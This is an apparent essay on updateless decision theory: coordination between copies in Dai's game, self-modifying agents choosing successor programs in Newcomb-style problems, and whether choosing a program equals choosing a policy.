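Under McAllister's conditions, each copy in effect treats the other's output as fixed and gives its best reply. A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own choice. If the copies can't randomise, every Nash equilibrium in Dai's game is worth 20. The coin game has two equilibria, one worth half as much as the other.

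McAllister showed that a UDT1 agent can win Dai's game, but his solution requires the copies to share the right M. If copy 1 used the surviving M that leads to AB and copy 2 used the one that leads to BA, both would output A and get nothing. Someone must select one M for both copies, which amounts to selecting the policy that UDT1.1 would find by searching.

The same problem arises when M is uncertain. Nesov suggested that a slight bias in the probabilities might be enough to coordinate the copies. For example, if M assigns a 51 per cent probability to copy 2 outputting B, copy 1 values A at 10.2 and B at 9.8, so it chooses A. If M also assigns a 51 per cent probability to copy 1 outputting A, copy 2 chooses B and the copies win. But both biases have to favour the same policy, and UDT1 does not ensure that they do.

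### The same game with programs as outputs

Neither Dai nor McAllister analysed the game with self-modifications as outputs, so the derivation below is new. Each copy learns its number and returns the text of a program. Omega runs each program with that copy's number as input, and the result counts as the copy's choice. Programs that crash or never return a choice can be ignored, since they win nothing.

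Only a program's responses to inputs 1 and 2 matter, so the programs fall into the same four groups as the mappings. For example, an AB program returns A on input 1 and B on input 2. The table gives the total for every combination.

| Copy 1 writes | Copy 2 writes AA | Copy 2 writes AB | Copy 2 writes BA | Copy 2 writes BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| AB | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| BA | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
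| BB | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Copies that chose the same action always lost in the original game, but copies that write the same program can win, because the program can choose different actions for different labels. They win 20 if both write AB or both write BA. If copy 1 writes AB and copy 2 writes BA, both choose A and get nothing, even though either program would have won if both copies had written it.

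Dai's argument against UDT1 now gives a different result. Suppose M is certain that the other copy writes whatever program this one writes. Then AA and BB are worth 0, while AB and BA are worth 20, so UDT1 rejects AA and BB. If both copies break the tie between AB and BA in favour of AB, they win and M's prediction is correct. In the original game, the same assumption made every option worth 0.

The link between the copies can be much weaker than this. Let c be the probability that the other copy writes a program from the same group, and suppose that otherwise it is equally likely to choose A or B. An AB or BA program is then worth 10 + 10c and an AA or BB program is worth 10 − 10c, so UDT1 prefers a program that can coordinate the copies whenever c is above zero.

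However, copy 1's program will never receive the input 2, so its response to that input has no direct effect. Copy 1 has a reason to care about this response only if M treats it as evidence of what copy 2 has written. If there is no such link, let r be the probability that copy 2 chooses B, whatever copy 1 writes. Then AA and AB are both worth 20r, and BA and BB are both worth 20(1 − r), so copy 1 is back to choosing between A and B. If r is one half for copy 1, and M is equally uninformative for copy 2, all four programs tie. An alphabetical tie-break then leads both copies to write AA and lose.

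M also fails if it wrongly links the other copy's program to its own. Suppose M predicts that the other copy will write the same program with A and B exchanged. An AB program then seems worth nothing, because the other copy would write BA. An AA program seems worth 20, because the other copy would write BB. If both copies follow this reasoning and break ties alike, they write the same constant program and get nothing.

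The copies share source code but run it on different inputs, so they may not choose compatible programs. For example, S might search through program texts in an order that depends on the label, so that copy 1 finds an AB program first and copy 2 finds a BA program first. To be sure of winning, the copies need a tie-break that ignores the label. The programs they write can differ in text, because any two AB programs work together.

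McAllister's condition of counterfactual accuracy excludes the link. If both copies write AB, changing only copy 1's program to BA would reduce the total to 0, but an M with the link predicts 20 because in it copy 2's program would change too. The copies still win under his conditions, but they already won when their outputs were A and B. Writing programs therefore helps UDT1 in this game only if, in M, one copy's output is evidence about the other's.

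UDT1.1 doesn't need this evidence because it considers what S would write on both labels together. There are 16 combinations of groups, and eight of them are worth 20. UDT1.1 selects one of the eight, and each copy writes its part. It might select AA for copy 1 and BB for copy 2, in which case the pair wins even though neither program contains a winning policy.

### Before and after the copies learn their numbers

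If S writes its program before Omega makes the copies, ordinary UDT1 is enough. S runs once, on an input such as "start", and returns the program's text, q. Omega copies q and runs it on both labels. M only has to predict how q responds to 1 and 2, so AB and BA programs are worth 20 and the others are worth nothing. It doesn't matter how S breaks the tie, because both copies inherit the same program. Nesov similarly observed that in the original game, the agent before the observation clearly controls both copies, but it is far from clear how a copy that has seen one label could control a copy that has seen the other.

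Copying alone does not cause the difficulty. Suppose the copies write their programs after Omega has made them but before they learn their numbers. Both copies of S then have the same input and, because S is deterministic, return the same output. M can assign probability 1 to the two texts matching, and the copies break ties in the same way. UDT1 again wins 20.

| When S writes the program | Input to S | What UDT1 needs in order to win |
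|---|---|---|
| Before copying | "start" | A correct prediction of how q responds to each label |
| After copying, before the numbers | The same for both copies | The same prediction, and the fact that S is deterministic |
| After the numbers | 1 for one copy, 2 for the other | A suitable M linking the two outputs, and a tie-break that ignores the label |

In the last case, UDT1 could also rely on one of McAllister's surviving versions of M, but somebody would have to supply it to both copies. The self-modification-only agent therefore still needs UDT1.1, or something that does the same job, whenever S itself may receive different inputs and the value of its output on one input depends on its output on another. Restricting the agent's outputs to programs lets it make some decisions earlier, but not before S first runs.

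### Players who want the same thing

In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Vladimir Slepnev argues that a player doesn't need to assume that the others use UDT. If all the players have the same utility function, "everyone using UDT" is a Nash equilibrium that gives each of them the highest possible expected utility. This is because if one player could do better by departing from the best joint policy, everybody would do better, so that policy would not have been the best.

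Slepnev's argument covers Dai's two-copy game and the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver reaches an exit and can't remember whether they have already passed an identical one. Treating the driver at each exit as a separate player turns the problem into a game between players with the same goal. Slepnev regards standard expected utility maximisation as UDT restricted to games with one player who forgets nothing.

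The argument doesn't remove the need for a shared tie-break. In Dai's game, AB and BA are equally good Nash equilibria. If one player follows AB while the other follows BA, they can end up with the same letter, even though each has done its part in an optimal policy. A player can safely rely on UDT alone only if the others will follow the same optimal policy.

Dai described his fix as straightforward only for agents that already have the same source code and preferences. One commenter imagined two agents with different code, labelled with a spade and a club instead of 1 and 2, which would have to agree on which label comes first. Somebody suggested alphabetical order, which puts clubs before spades, while somebody else cited bridge, in which spades come first. If the spade agent used alphabetical order and the club agent used the order from bridge, each would consider itself second, so both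 would choose B and get nothing.

### Agents with different preferences

Dai also proposed a harder game for two agents that differ only in their preferences. They know each other's source code, and they can't choose at random. Each chooses C or D. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

| | Second agent chooses C | Second agent chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses C | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
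| First agent chooses D | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

Both agents would rather coordinate than fail, but each prefers to be the one that chooses D. Under UDT1, if each assumes the other will make the same choice, both options are worth nothing. If each assumes the other will make the opposite choice, C is worth 4 and D is worth 5, so both choose D and get nothing.

Dai compared this game with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If two agents are sure to make the same choice, they need only compare 3 with 1, and both cooperate. In Dai's game, this doesn't help, because every matching pair of choices is worth nothing.

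UDT1.1 can't settle the game either, because it picks the policy that maximises a single utility function. The first agent ranks highest the policy in which it chooses D and the second agent chooses C, and the second agent ranks the reverse highest. Neither agent has a tie for best policy, so a fixed tie-breaking rule never applies. If each agent carries out its part of the policy it ranks highest, both choose D.

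Writing programs leads to the same result. Suppose each agent writes a program that learns whether it is acting for the first agent or the second. The first agent writes "D for the first, C for the second" and the second agent writes "C for the first, D for the second". Either program would succeed if both agents adopted it. But each agent runs its own program, so both play D. An M that predicted identical programs would be wrong, because the agents evaluate the programs with different utility functions.

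Slepnev suggests in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* that his approach could extend to players with different utility functions if some group of them can jointly enforce their highest possible expected utilities, although UDT doesn't support that kind of decision. Dai's game doesn't meet this condition, because neither agent can secure a payoff of 5 alone and they can't both get it.

If Dai allowed random choices, the agents could reach an equilibrium in which each chooses D with probability 5/9. Each would then expect 20/9, or about 2.2, which is less than the 4 that the worse-off agent gets when they coordinate. Transfers would help more than randomising. If both agents could commit in advance to having the one that received 5 give the other 0.5, each would end up with 4.5 whichever of them chose D. Both agents would then be indifferent between the two outcomes, and a shared tie-break would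 be enough for them to coordinate.

Without transfers, Dai saw no principled way for the agents to decide between the two good outcomes. He thought they might have to rely on arbitrary details of how they were built. Since logical dependence had failed to coordinate even two copies with the same goal, he doubted that it could always produce a fair outcome among agents with different goals. He suggested that someone might have to specify a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and work out how to get the agents to accept it.

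## Does rewriting itself make an agent updateless?

So far, S has used UDT1 or UDT1.1 to choose its program. But an agent can choose among programs using any decision theory, including one that disagrees with UDT. If all such agents wrote updateless successors, it would hardly matter which theory they started with. The usual test case is an agent that follows causal decision theory and expects to face Newcomb's problem.

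### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor presents an agent with two boxes. Box A visibly contains $1,000, and box B is closed. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only B ("one-boxing"). The predictor put $1,000,000 in B if it predicted one-boxing and left B empty otherwise. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) adds that the agent has watched a thousand earlier games in which the predictor was always right.

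Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by its physical effects. According to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a web article that argues for rival theories, a causal agent imagines a different act, holds everything earlier fixed, and works out what would follow. The contents of B are already in place, so the agent gives B the same probability p of being full whatever it does. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes whatever p is. The predictor has foreseen this, so B is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

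Evidential decision theory (EDT) instead treats the act as evidence. One-boxing is evidence that B is almost certainly full, so an evidential agent one-boxes and gets the million. A UDT agent also one-boxes, because the output of its algorithm determines both its choice and the prediction. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor is paying people to be irrational, like someone who rewards people for believing that the sky is green.

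### An agent that rewrites itself at 7am

Even a causal agent has reason to become a one-boxer if it can do so before the predictor examines it. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that irrevocably resolves to one-box before that examination. The resolution causes the predictor to fill box B, so under CDT, the agent should make it. Self-modifying to one-box has the same effect.

Suppose a causal agent gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7am and will face the boxes at 9am. The predictor examines its code at either 6am or 8am. Either way, the predictor accounts for the rewrite and correctly predicts what the 9am program will do. The new program will know when the examination took place, so the agent can give it a separate instruction for each case. The table compares the causal agent with one that evaluates the same programs by UDT.

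| Examination | Rule used at 7am | Value of an instruction to one-box | Value of an instruction to two-box | Instruction chosen | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6am | CDT | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | Two-box | $1,000 |
| 6am | UDT | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | One-box | $1,000,000 |
| 8am | CDT | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | One-box | $1,000,000 |
| 8am | UDT | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | One-box | $1,000,000 |

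The causal agent writes a program that one-boxes only if the predictor examined its code after 7am. If the predictor is equally likely to have examined the code before or after 7am, this program earns $500,500 on average, whereas a UDT agent's program earns $1,000,000.

The two agents have the same programs to choose from, the same utility function and the same predictor, and differ only in how they evaluate the programs. The UDT agent treats the 6am prediction as depending on its choice, and the CDT agent doesn't. In McAllister's notation, this difference is in M. Putting an M that reflects only causal effects into UDT1's formula would reproduce the causal agent's choices here, but this would be another example of the freedom that led Nesov to call the theory vacuous.

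A causal agent rewriting itself at 7am has a reason to include the exception for early examinations. Nothing it does then can change a prediction based on its 6am code, so by its reasoning, leaving out the exception gives up $1,000 for nothing. Some forum readers have objected that programs that always one-box end up richer, so an agent that wants money should write one. But the causal agent considers only what its act at 7am would change, not how rich each kind of program ends up. The objection would be right if creating a successor made the predictor start again with a new examination.

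The exception also requires the new program to tell the two cases apart. If it can't, it must either always one-box or always two-box. Let s be the agent's probability at 7am that the examination is still to come. Compared with always two-boxing, always one-boxing gains $999,000 if the examination comes later and loses $1,000 if it has already happened. If s is above one in a thousand, the causal agent therefore writes a program that always one-boxes. That program also gets the million from the 6am predictor, although the causal agent expected one-boxing to lose $1,000 in that case.

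Arbital applies the same reasoning to a Prisoner's Dilemma against a clone. If somebody cloned the agent after 7am, its new program cooperates with the clone, and each copy gets 3 under the payoffs used earlier. If somebody cloned it at 6am, its new program defects and each copy gets 1, even though both copies rewrite themselves into identical programs at 7am.

A causal agent that can't rewrite itself may pay to restrict its own later choices. In Arbital's example, it pays $100 for an assistant who will threaten to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. Once the predictor has acted, the same agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. A rewrite ends this conflict because the agent is no longer causal at 9am, so it doesn't object to the earlier plan. But the rewrite doesn't recover the money the agent loses if the predictor examined it at 6am, before the rewrite.

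### Would an earlier rewrite be enough?

If the agent had modified itself at 5am, it would have written a program that one-boxes in both cases, so a defender of CDT might say that it modified itself too late. But modifying itself earlier won't always help. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2009) considers a predictor that makes its prediction before the agent is born. Even an agent that can bind itself to any future course of action can't causally influence that prediction, so a causal agent will take both boxes and get $1,000.

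The cut-off applies to the origin of the predictor's information, not to the time of the prediction, so the program still two-boxes against a prediction made at 9am from a 6am scan. In the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky noted that estimates based on how often agents of a given kind behave in a certain way also count as coming from before 7am. Such estimates rest on the conditions that produced the agent, which no rewrite can affect. The program could therefore two-box against a predictor that first meets the agent years after the rewrite.

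Later rewrites don't help either. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that all further agents the new program creates inherit the original cut-off. If the 7am program writes another program at noon, that program's decisions also depend on whether the predictor's knowledge came from before or after 7am. To avoid every such loss, the agent would have to modify itself before anything existed from which somebody could predict it.

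Meacham also rejects the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. His reason is that giving an agent the ability to bind itself changes the decision problem. Saying that the agent would have done well with more options doesn't explain why it should choose badly with the options it has.

He then constructs a rule that gives an agent the benefits of binding without requiring it to bind itself. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem includes the agent's beliefs at the time. The strategy's "committal expected utility" is

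CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, iu is the agent's initial utility function, and ic(w : CS) is its initial probability for w on the supposition that it follows the strategy. The agent finds the best strategy and performs the act that this strategy assigns to its current problem. As in UDT, what it has learned can affect its act but not how it ranks the strategies.

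This is very close to UDT1.1, with the strategy in place of the mapping f and the initial probabilities in place of the prior. It shows that an agent can choose from an earlier standpoint without ever having rewritten itself. But Meacham leaves open whether the supposition in ic(w : CS) is evidential or causal. On the causal version, the agent would still two-box against a predictor that made its prediction before the agent was born, since following a strategy doesn't cause such a prediction. On the evidential version, the agent would one-box even if both boxes were transparent, a result Meacham counts as counterintuitive.

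### Agents that update

In the 7am example, the causal agent goes wrong because it ignores a logical dependence, not because it has learned too much. UDT also differs from most theories because it judges plans by the prior. We can see what rewriting does when updating is the only problem by considering an evidential agent.

Meacham describes a bet on each of ten baseball games, based on a case by Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of beating the Red Sox in each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether the bet will win or lose.

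If an evidential agent hears that it will win its bet, it bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1. If it hears that it will lose, it also bets on the Red Sox, because it would lose $1 instead of $2. Over ten bets, it can therefore expect to win once and lose nine times, for a total loss of $7. Always betting on the Yankees would make $7. If the agent can bind itself before it hears the predictor, it commits to the Yankees and can expect to end up $14 better off than if it decided afresh each time.

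For an evidential agent, the cut-off is therefore what it already knows when it rewrites itself. As long as it doesn't yet know what the predictor did, its choice of program is evidence about the prediction, even if the prediction was made before the agent existed. It therefore rewrites itself to one-box.

Counterfactual mugging distinguishes the three rules. Suppose, as in Dai's version, that Omega asks for the money when the coin lands heads, and that it asks the program the agent has written. The table shows which program each rule selects. These results follow from the definitions but do not come from any of the works discussed here.

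| Situation when the agent rewrites itself | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know how the coin landed, and Omega has yet to examine it | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| It doesn't know how the coin landed, but Omega has already made its prediction | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| It knows that the coin landed heads | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

In the first situation, all three agents count the reward, so they all favour paying. In the second, the causal agent treats the prediction as fixed, so it sees paying as only an even chance of losing $100. In the third, the causal and evidential agents have updated, so they ignore the reward on tails. Only the UDT agent writes the same program in all three situations, so the timing of the rewrite doesn't matter for it here.

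The table also helps to interpret Yudkowsky's claim in *Timeless Decision Theory* that causal and evidential agents, given the option, will modify themselves to imitate a "timeless" agent on a large class of problems. Timeless decision theory (TDT) treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation, which a predictor may also have carried out. A timeless agent therefore one-boxes whether the predictor examined it at 6am or 8am. The causal agent's successor one-boxes only if the examination took place at 8am, after the rewrite. For causal agents, the class therefore excludes problems where the prediction is based on anything earlier than the rewrite.

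An agent can imitate TDT without becoming updateless. Yudkowsky commented on Dai's post that he did not know how to handle counterfactual mugging, and that it lay outside the class of problems his theory covered. TDT cannot return to the probabilities the agent held before it saw the coin. But a causal agent that rewrites itself before both the toss and the prediction writes a program that pays, so in this problem its successor is closer to UDT than TDT is.

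Rewriting also doesn't lead a causal agent to pursue every favourable correlation. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a gene makes people more likely both to chew gum and to develop fatal throat abscesses, although chewing gum offers some protection. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Avoiding gum would be evidence that the agent lacks the gene, but a causal agent never has a reason to commit to avoiding it, because no commitment could change the agent's genes.

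### Dai's exceptionless theory

Dai considered a more general version of the causal agent's rewrite in the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He imagined that Omega asks two people to each design an AI. The AIs face some single-player problems, including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, and then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each other without seeing each other's source code. Each designer receives their own AI's total score.

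Dai thought that the designers would want their AIs to defect, because neither designer's choice influences the other's. If the AIs' decision theory recommended cooperation, the designers would add an exception for this game. He therefore looked for a theory that would never give a designer a reason to add one.

Dai's answer was that the AI should do what its creator would have wanted. Suppose the creator had enough time and computing power to write a table listing the best output for every input the AI might receive. On input X, the AI works out which output the table would list for X and returns it. The creator would fill in the table using its own decision theory and the beliefs and preferences it had when it wrote the AI. One commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory. Another objected that human creators run on brains, not decision theories. Dai suggested approximating a person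 by a mixture of theories, priors and utility functions.

The table is a policy, and the creator evaluates it without the AI's later observations. In counterfactual mugging, the AI therefore pays even after learning that the coin went against it, as long as Omega examines it after its creation. The theory is updateless to this extent. However, the AI inherits its creator's view of what depends on what. Dai conjectured that the theory would be equivalent to TDT if the creator used TDT. If the creator used CDT, he expected the AI to one-box in Newcomb's problem and defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

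A causal creator treats the two problems differently because only the predictor in Newcomb's problem can examine the AI. The predictor looks at the finished program, so writing a one-boxer causes it to fill box B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program can't affect the probability r that the opponent cooperates. With the same payoffs as before, an AI that cooperates can expect 3r and one that defects can expect 5r + (1 − r), or 1 + 4r, so defection is better for every r. Dai doubted that AIs could always prove what code they were running. If two of them came from different planets, for instance, one might be able to fake any evidence that the other could check.

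Yudkowsky objected that holding r fixed repeats the mistake of holding the contents of box B fixed. He also argued that hidden code doesn't make the designers' choices independent. Dai had confidently predicted that almost any designer would choose defection, even though he had never seen their programs. If similar reasoning leads designers everywhere to the same answer, their choices are correlated. Yudkowsky added that if Dai watched three encounters between alien civilisations end in mutual cooperation, he would surely expect the fourth to end the same way.

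According to Yudkowsky, TDT needs no exception, because it recommends cooperating only if doing so makes the other side's cooperation sufficiently more likely. Let c be the probability that the other AI makes the same choice as the first, whether the first cooperates or defects. Cooperating is then worth 3c and defecting is worth 5 − 4c, so TDT recommends cooperating if c is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent, and defecting otherwise.

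Dai answered that only an agent that already used TDT would reason this way. Yudkowsky accepted that a purely causal agent would not turn itself into a purely timeless one. They agreed about how a causal agent would rewrite itself, but disagreed about how closely strangers' choices are correlated and about what a designer who isn't already committed to CDT should build.

Dai argued for building defectors even if TDT became popular. Suppose a fraction t of all AIs use TDT, the rest always defect, and nobody can tell them apart. If the TDT agents cooperate, each expects a payoff of 3t. If they defect, each gets 1, so they should cooperate if t is above one third. But each defector then expects 1 + 4t. If half of all AIs use TDT, the defectors get 3 on average and the TDT agents get 1.5.

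In Dai's view, an exceptionless AI would never do worse than a TDT agent in the same world, but a world full of exceptionless AIs would do worse (1 each, with these payoffs) than a world full of TDT agents (3 each). Yudkowsky replied that a predictable decision to build defectors would change how TDT agents behave. If so many designers followed Dai's advice that t fell below one third, the TDT agents would defect too, and the exceptionless AIs would lose their advantage.

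### Should we trust an agent's choice of successor?

The researcher Scott Garrabrant uses "son of X" for the agent that an agent running decision theory X would turn itself into. Arbital uses "Son-of-CDT" in the same way for the program with the 7am cut-off. Garrabrant objects to relying on such agents because he finds them opaque and unmotivated. They are opaque because we must work out which program X would write and then what that program would do. They are unmotivated because anyone with a good independent reason to favour the successor's way of deciding would have given it its own name, instead of describing it by the theory that produced it.

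A commenter replied that if we trust X's decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself with son of X, and that if we don't trust them, we are in trouble anyway. On this view, we have no more need to analyse son of X than anything else X might decide to do.

The reply is convincing to someone who already accepts CDT, but it can't help justify CDT. Someone who thinks CDT is correct should be content with the 7am program, including its exception, because every instruction in it is the best one by CDT's standards. Someone who rejects CDT because it two-boxes will find the same fault in its successor whenever the predictor's information comes from before the rewrite, because CDT chose the successor's instructions by the same calculation that leads it to two-box.

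Garrabrant sees a close connection between updatelessness and "son of". He describes a limited agent that, before learning the results of larger calculations, chooses which program it will run once it has more computing power. The later agent then follows a policy chosen from an earlier standpoint, which is what being updateless means to him. He leaves open which decision theory the limited agent uses to choose the program, so on his account many theories have updateless versions, and son of CDT is the updateless version of CDT. In this broader sense, rewriting makes an agent updateless but doesn't make it follow UDT. Another commenter added that the resulting agent's values are still not right, because they ignore possibilities that don't lie in the future of the rewrite.

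One could classify the causal agent's successor under a better theory by attributing different preferences to it. In the discussion under Dai's post, one participant described it as a TDT agent that prefers $1,000 to $1,000,000 in any Newcomb's problem set up before a certain date. Someone replied that this uses "preference" so loosely that the word could apply to ripples in a pond. At 7am the causal agent wanted as much money as possible, and it wrote the exception for those earlier problems because it expected to gain another $1,000.

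## Is choosing a program the same as choosing a policy?

The payoff of the causal agent's 7am program depends on which boxes the program takes, not on its length, speed or wording. But in some problems, programs that carry out the same policy earn different amounts, so an agent can't always pick the best policy and then write any program that carries it out.

### Equivalent programs with different payoffs

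Suppose a client sends a program a whole number n, up to ten billion, and asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The client pays 50 for a correct answer within one second and nothing for a late one. The computer can do a billion additions a second. The table shows what three programs earn if n is ten billion.

| Program | Running time | Storage | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the numbers one at a time | 10 seconds | Almost none | 0 |
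| Calculate n(n + 1)/2 | Far less than a second | Almost none | 50 |
| Look up n in a ready-made table of answers | Far less than a second | About 100 gigabytes, at a rent of 20 | 30 |

All three programs give the same answer for every n, so they compute the same mapping. In McAllister's notation, UDT1.1 evaluates a mapping f using the probabilities M(f, E), which don't depend on how a program computes f. UDT1.1 therefore assigns all three programs the same value, although they earn 0, 50 and 30.

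A program's source text can also affect its payoff. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, where the left pays 10 and the right pays nothing. A predictor also reads the agent's code and pays 100 if it contains a certain comment, which is a note for human readers that the computer ignores. A program that presses left earns 110 with the comment and 10 without it, while one that presses right earns 100 with the comment and nothing without it.

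To evaluate "press left", M has to assume something about the code that does the pressing. If it assumes that the agent keeps its present code, which lacks the comment, UDT1.1 presses left and gets 10. M might instead estimate the chance that the code contains the comment from how common the comment is among programs that make the same choice. If 5 per cent of left-pressing programs and 50 per cent of right-pressing programs contain it, left is worth 10 + 5 = 15 and right is worth 50, so UDT1.1 presses right. An agent that can choose its own program writes one that presses left and contains the comment, and gets 110.

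A program that always finishes determines a mapping from observations to actions, but different programs can produce the same mapping. In this respect, self-modification is the more general choice, and choosing a policy is the special case in which only the mapping affects the payoff. Earlier versions of LessWrong's entry on UDT obscured the difference by equating the best "algorithm" with the best mapping. A later version replaced "algorithm" with "policy".

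If there are infinitely many possible inputs, mappings outnumber programs, so most mappings have no program that computes them. But an agent that is itself a program couldn't carry out those mappings either.

The self-modification-only agent still fits the form of UDT, as shown earlier. In that derivation, the text q is the output of S, so the formula can give different values to two texts that compute the same mapping. Replacing the choice of q with a choice of q's mapping would be a mistake. But S is also a program, so the same problem applies to S. If the predictor reads S instead of q, or if S takes two seconds to decide what to write for the client, a better choice of q won't help.

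### Letting the agent rank programs

The repair is to rank programs directly. For every text q, the agent computes

EU(q) = Σ M(q, E) U(E)

and writes the program with the highest total. This is McAllister's formula for UDT1.1 with q in place of f, a substitution that he doesn't make himself.

Each mapping then corresponds to the class of programs that compute it. A mapping is worth as much as the best program in its class, so "press left" is worth 110 and "press right" is worth 100. Choosing the best class and then its best member gives the same result as searching all programs at once. If every program in a class has the same value, the agent can ignore the differences between them and use UDT1.1. Programs that never finish on some inputs need classes of their own.

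The maximisation rule stays the same, but its domain changes from mappings to programs. M now has to estimate how long q will run, how much memory it will use, and how anyone who reads it will react. It doesn't have to sort programs into classes, which would be impossible in general because no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they compute the same mapping.

The search also becomes much larger. The earlier example with ten inputs had 1,024 mappings, but there are about 10³⁰ texts that are exactly 100 bits long. S would need shortcuts, and any time it spent searching would count towards the client's deadline.

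Ranking programs has a precedent outside the debate about UDT. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argued that no real agent can meet the demands of perfect rationality. They proposed "bounded optimality" instead, which requires an agent's program to solve the constrained optimisation problem set by its architecture and task environment. The best program may therefore differ between machines. For example, if the client's computer could do a hundred billion additions a second, adding the numbers one at a time would take a tenth of a second and earn the full 50.

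One could also keep the mappings and describe the outputs in more detail. If a correct answer after ten seconds counts as a different output from a correct answer after a millisecond, UDT1.1 can distinguish the slow program from the fast one. This works well for deadlines, but the output would have to include the program's own text to account for the comment in the code. Choosing a mapping would then amount to choosing a program.

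### Problems that pay only for decisions

Yudkowsky defends setting some of these problems aside. In his "Alphabetical Box" example, box A contains $1,000 and box B contains $2,000. A superintelligence will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent picks the box that comes first in the alphabet, and picks it for that reason. The superintelligence monitors the agent's reasoning, so taking A in order to save her doesn't count. Two programs that both take A can therefore get very different results.

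An agent that can rewrite itself should add an exception to its code for this one choice, and Yudkowsky would think poorly of a decision algorithm that did not. But he denies that the case shows a defect in maximising expected utility, because the superintelligence is prejudiced in favour of one algorithm, and someone could equally well invent a problem that punishes alphabetisers.

He therefore judges decision theories on "decision-determined" problems, where the payoffs depend on no property of the agent except what it decides, or would decide, in choices it actually faces. Newcomb's problem qualifies. The agent's decision determines both what goes into box B and which boxes the agent receives, so an agent that one-boxes for a silly reason gets the same million as any other. Nozick's original version doesn't qualify, because his predictor leaves B empty for anyone who decides by tossing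 a coin.

Whether a problem is decision-determined depends on the mechanism that produces the payoffs, not on past results. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines, A and B. Everyone who took A was ill for a week, and everyone who took B was ill for a month. Suppose B causes a month's illness in people with one genotype and a day's illness in people with another, and by chance only people with the first genotype have taken it. The problem isn't decision-determined because the payoffs depend on genotype as well as choice, even though past results make them seem to depend only on choice. Anyone who knows they have the second genotype should take B.

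Yudkowsky then constructs an agent called Gloria, who knows how the payoffs in a decision-determined problem depend on decisions and makes the decision with the highest expected utility. No other agent can systematically do better than Gloria on these problems. For the same reason, an agent can rank mappings instead of programs without doing worse if the mapping alone determines the payoffs.

This last condition is broader than Yudkowsky's, and UDT needs the broader one. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, Omega's reward on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads, a choice the agent never faces if the coin lands tails. The problem is therefore not decision-determined in Yudkowsky's sense, although two programs with the same mapping would get the same payoffs.

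A problem can be set up so that a particular program always loses, even if the payoff depends only on decisions. In a familiar example from this literature, an experimenter runs a fixed program, S0, on a choice between two boxes and puts 100 in the box that S0 doesn't take. Any agent that takes the full box gets the 100, whatever its code, but S0 always takes the empty one. S0 can't be Gloria, because if S0 knew which box was full, it would take that box. If an agent running S0 can rewrite itself before the choice, it could still win, because its successor could simulate S0 and take the other box.

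Yudkowsky's main real-life example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert and promises a driver $100 for a lift. The driver will spend $20 on food and petrol, so if he is selfish, he stops only for someone who seems likely to pay. Yudkowsky grants that the problem isn't strictly decision-determined, because how readily people blush may depend on how they reason, and some people wrongly believe that they will pay.

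Suppose rescue is worth $1,000 to the hitchhiker, and two programs would both pay the driver $100 afterwards. The first program's reasoning shows on the hitchhiker's face, so the driver trusts it with probability 0.6. The driver trusts the second with probability 0.9. The first program has an expected value of 0.6 × $900 = $540 and the second 0.9 × $900 = $810, although both follow the policy of paying.

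Yudkowsky argues against causal decision theory that a calculation ignoring even a slight dependence on an agent's disposition, such as 0.0001, is wrong by a corresponding amount. The same argument counts against ignoring a slight dependence on source code. His restriction on which problems to consider is useful for comparing decision theories, but an agent choosing its successor can't limit itself to problems that suit that comparison.

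### Success and rationality

In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), an agent asks what would happen if its decision function gave one output or another. Its defenders say that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on all fair problems, roughly those where the outcome depends only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behaviour. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes the comparison itself in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

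Schwarz replies that nobody has an independent test of fairness that favours FDT. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. Defenders of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome also depends on the contents of a closed box, which the agent can't control.

How we measure success also matters. In one of Schwarz's examples, a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Suppose ruin costs $1,000, and the blackmailer always approaches people who would pay but has only probability e of approaching someone who would refuse. Over all cases, payers lose $1 and refusers lose $1,000e on average, so refusing is better if e is below one in a thousand. Among people the blackmailer has approached, payers lose $1 and refusers lose $1,000, so paying is better. Schwarz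 thinks the second comparison is closer to the right test of a decision theory.

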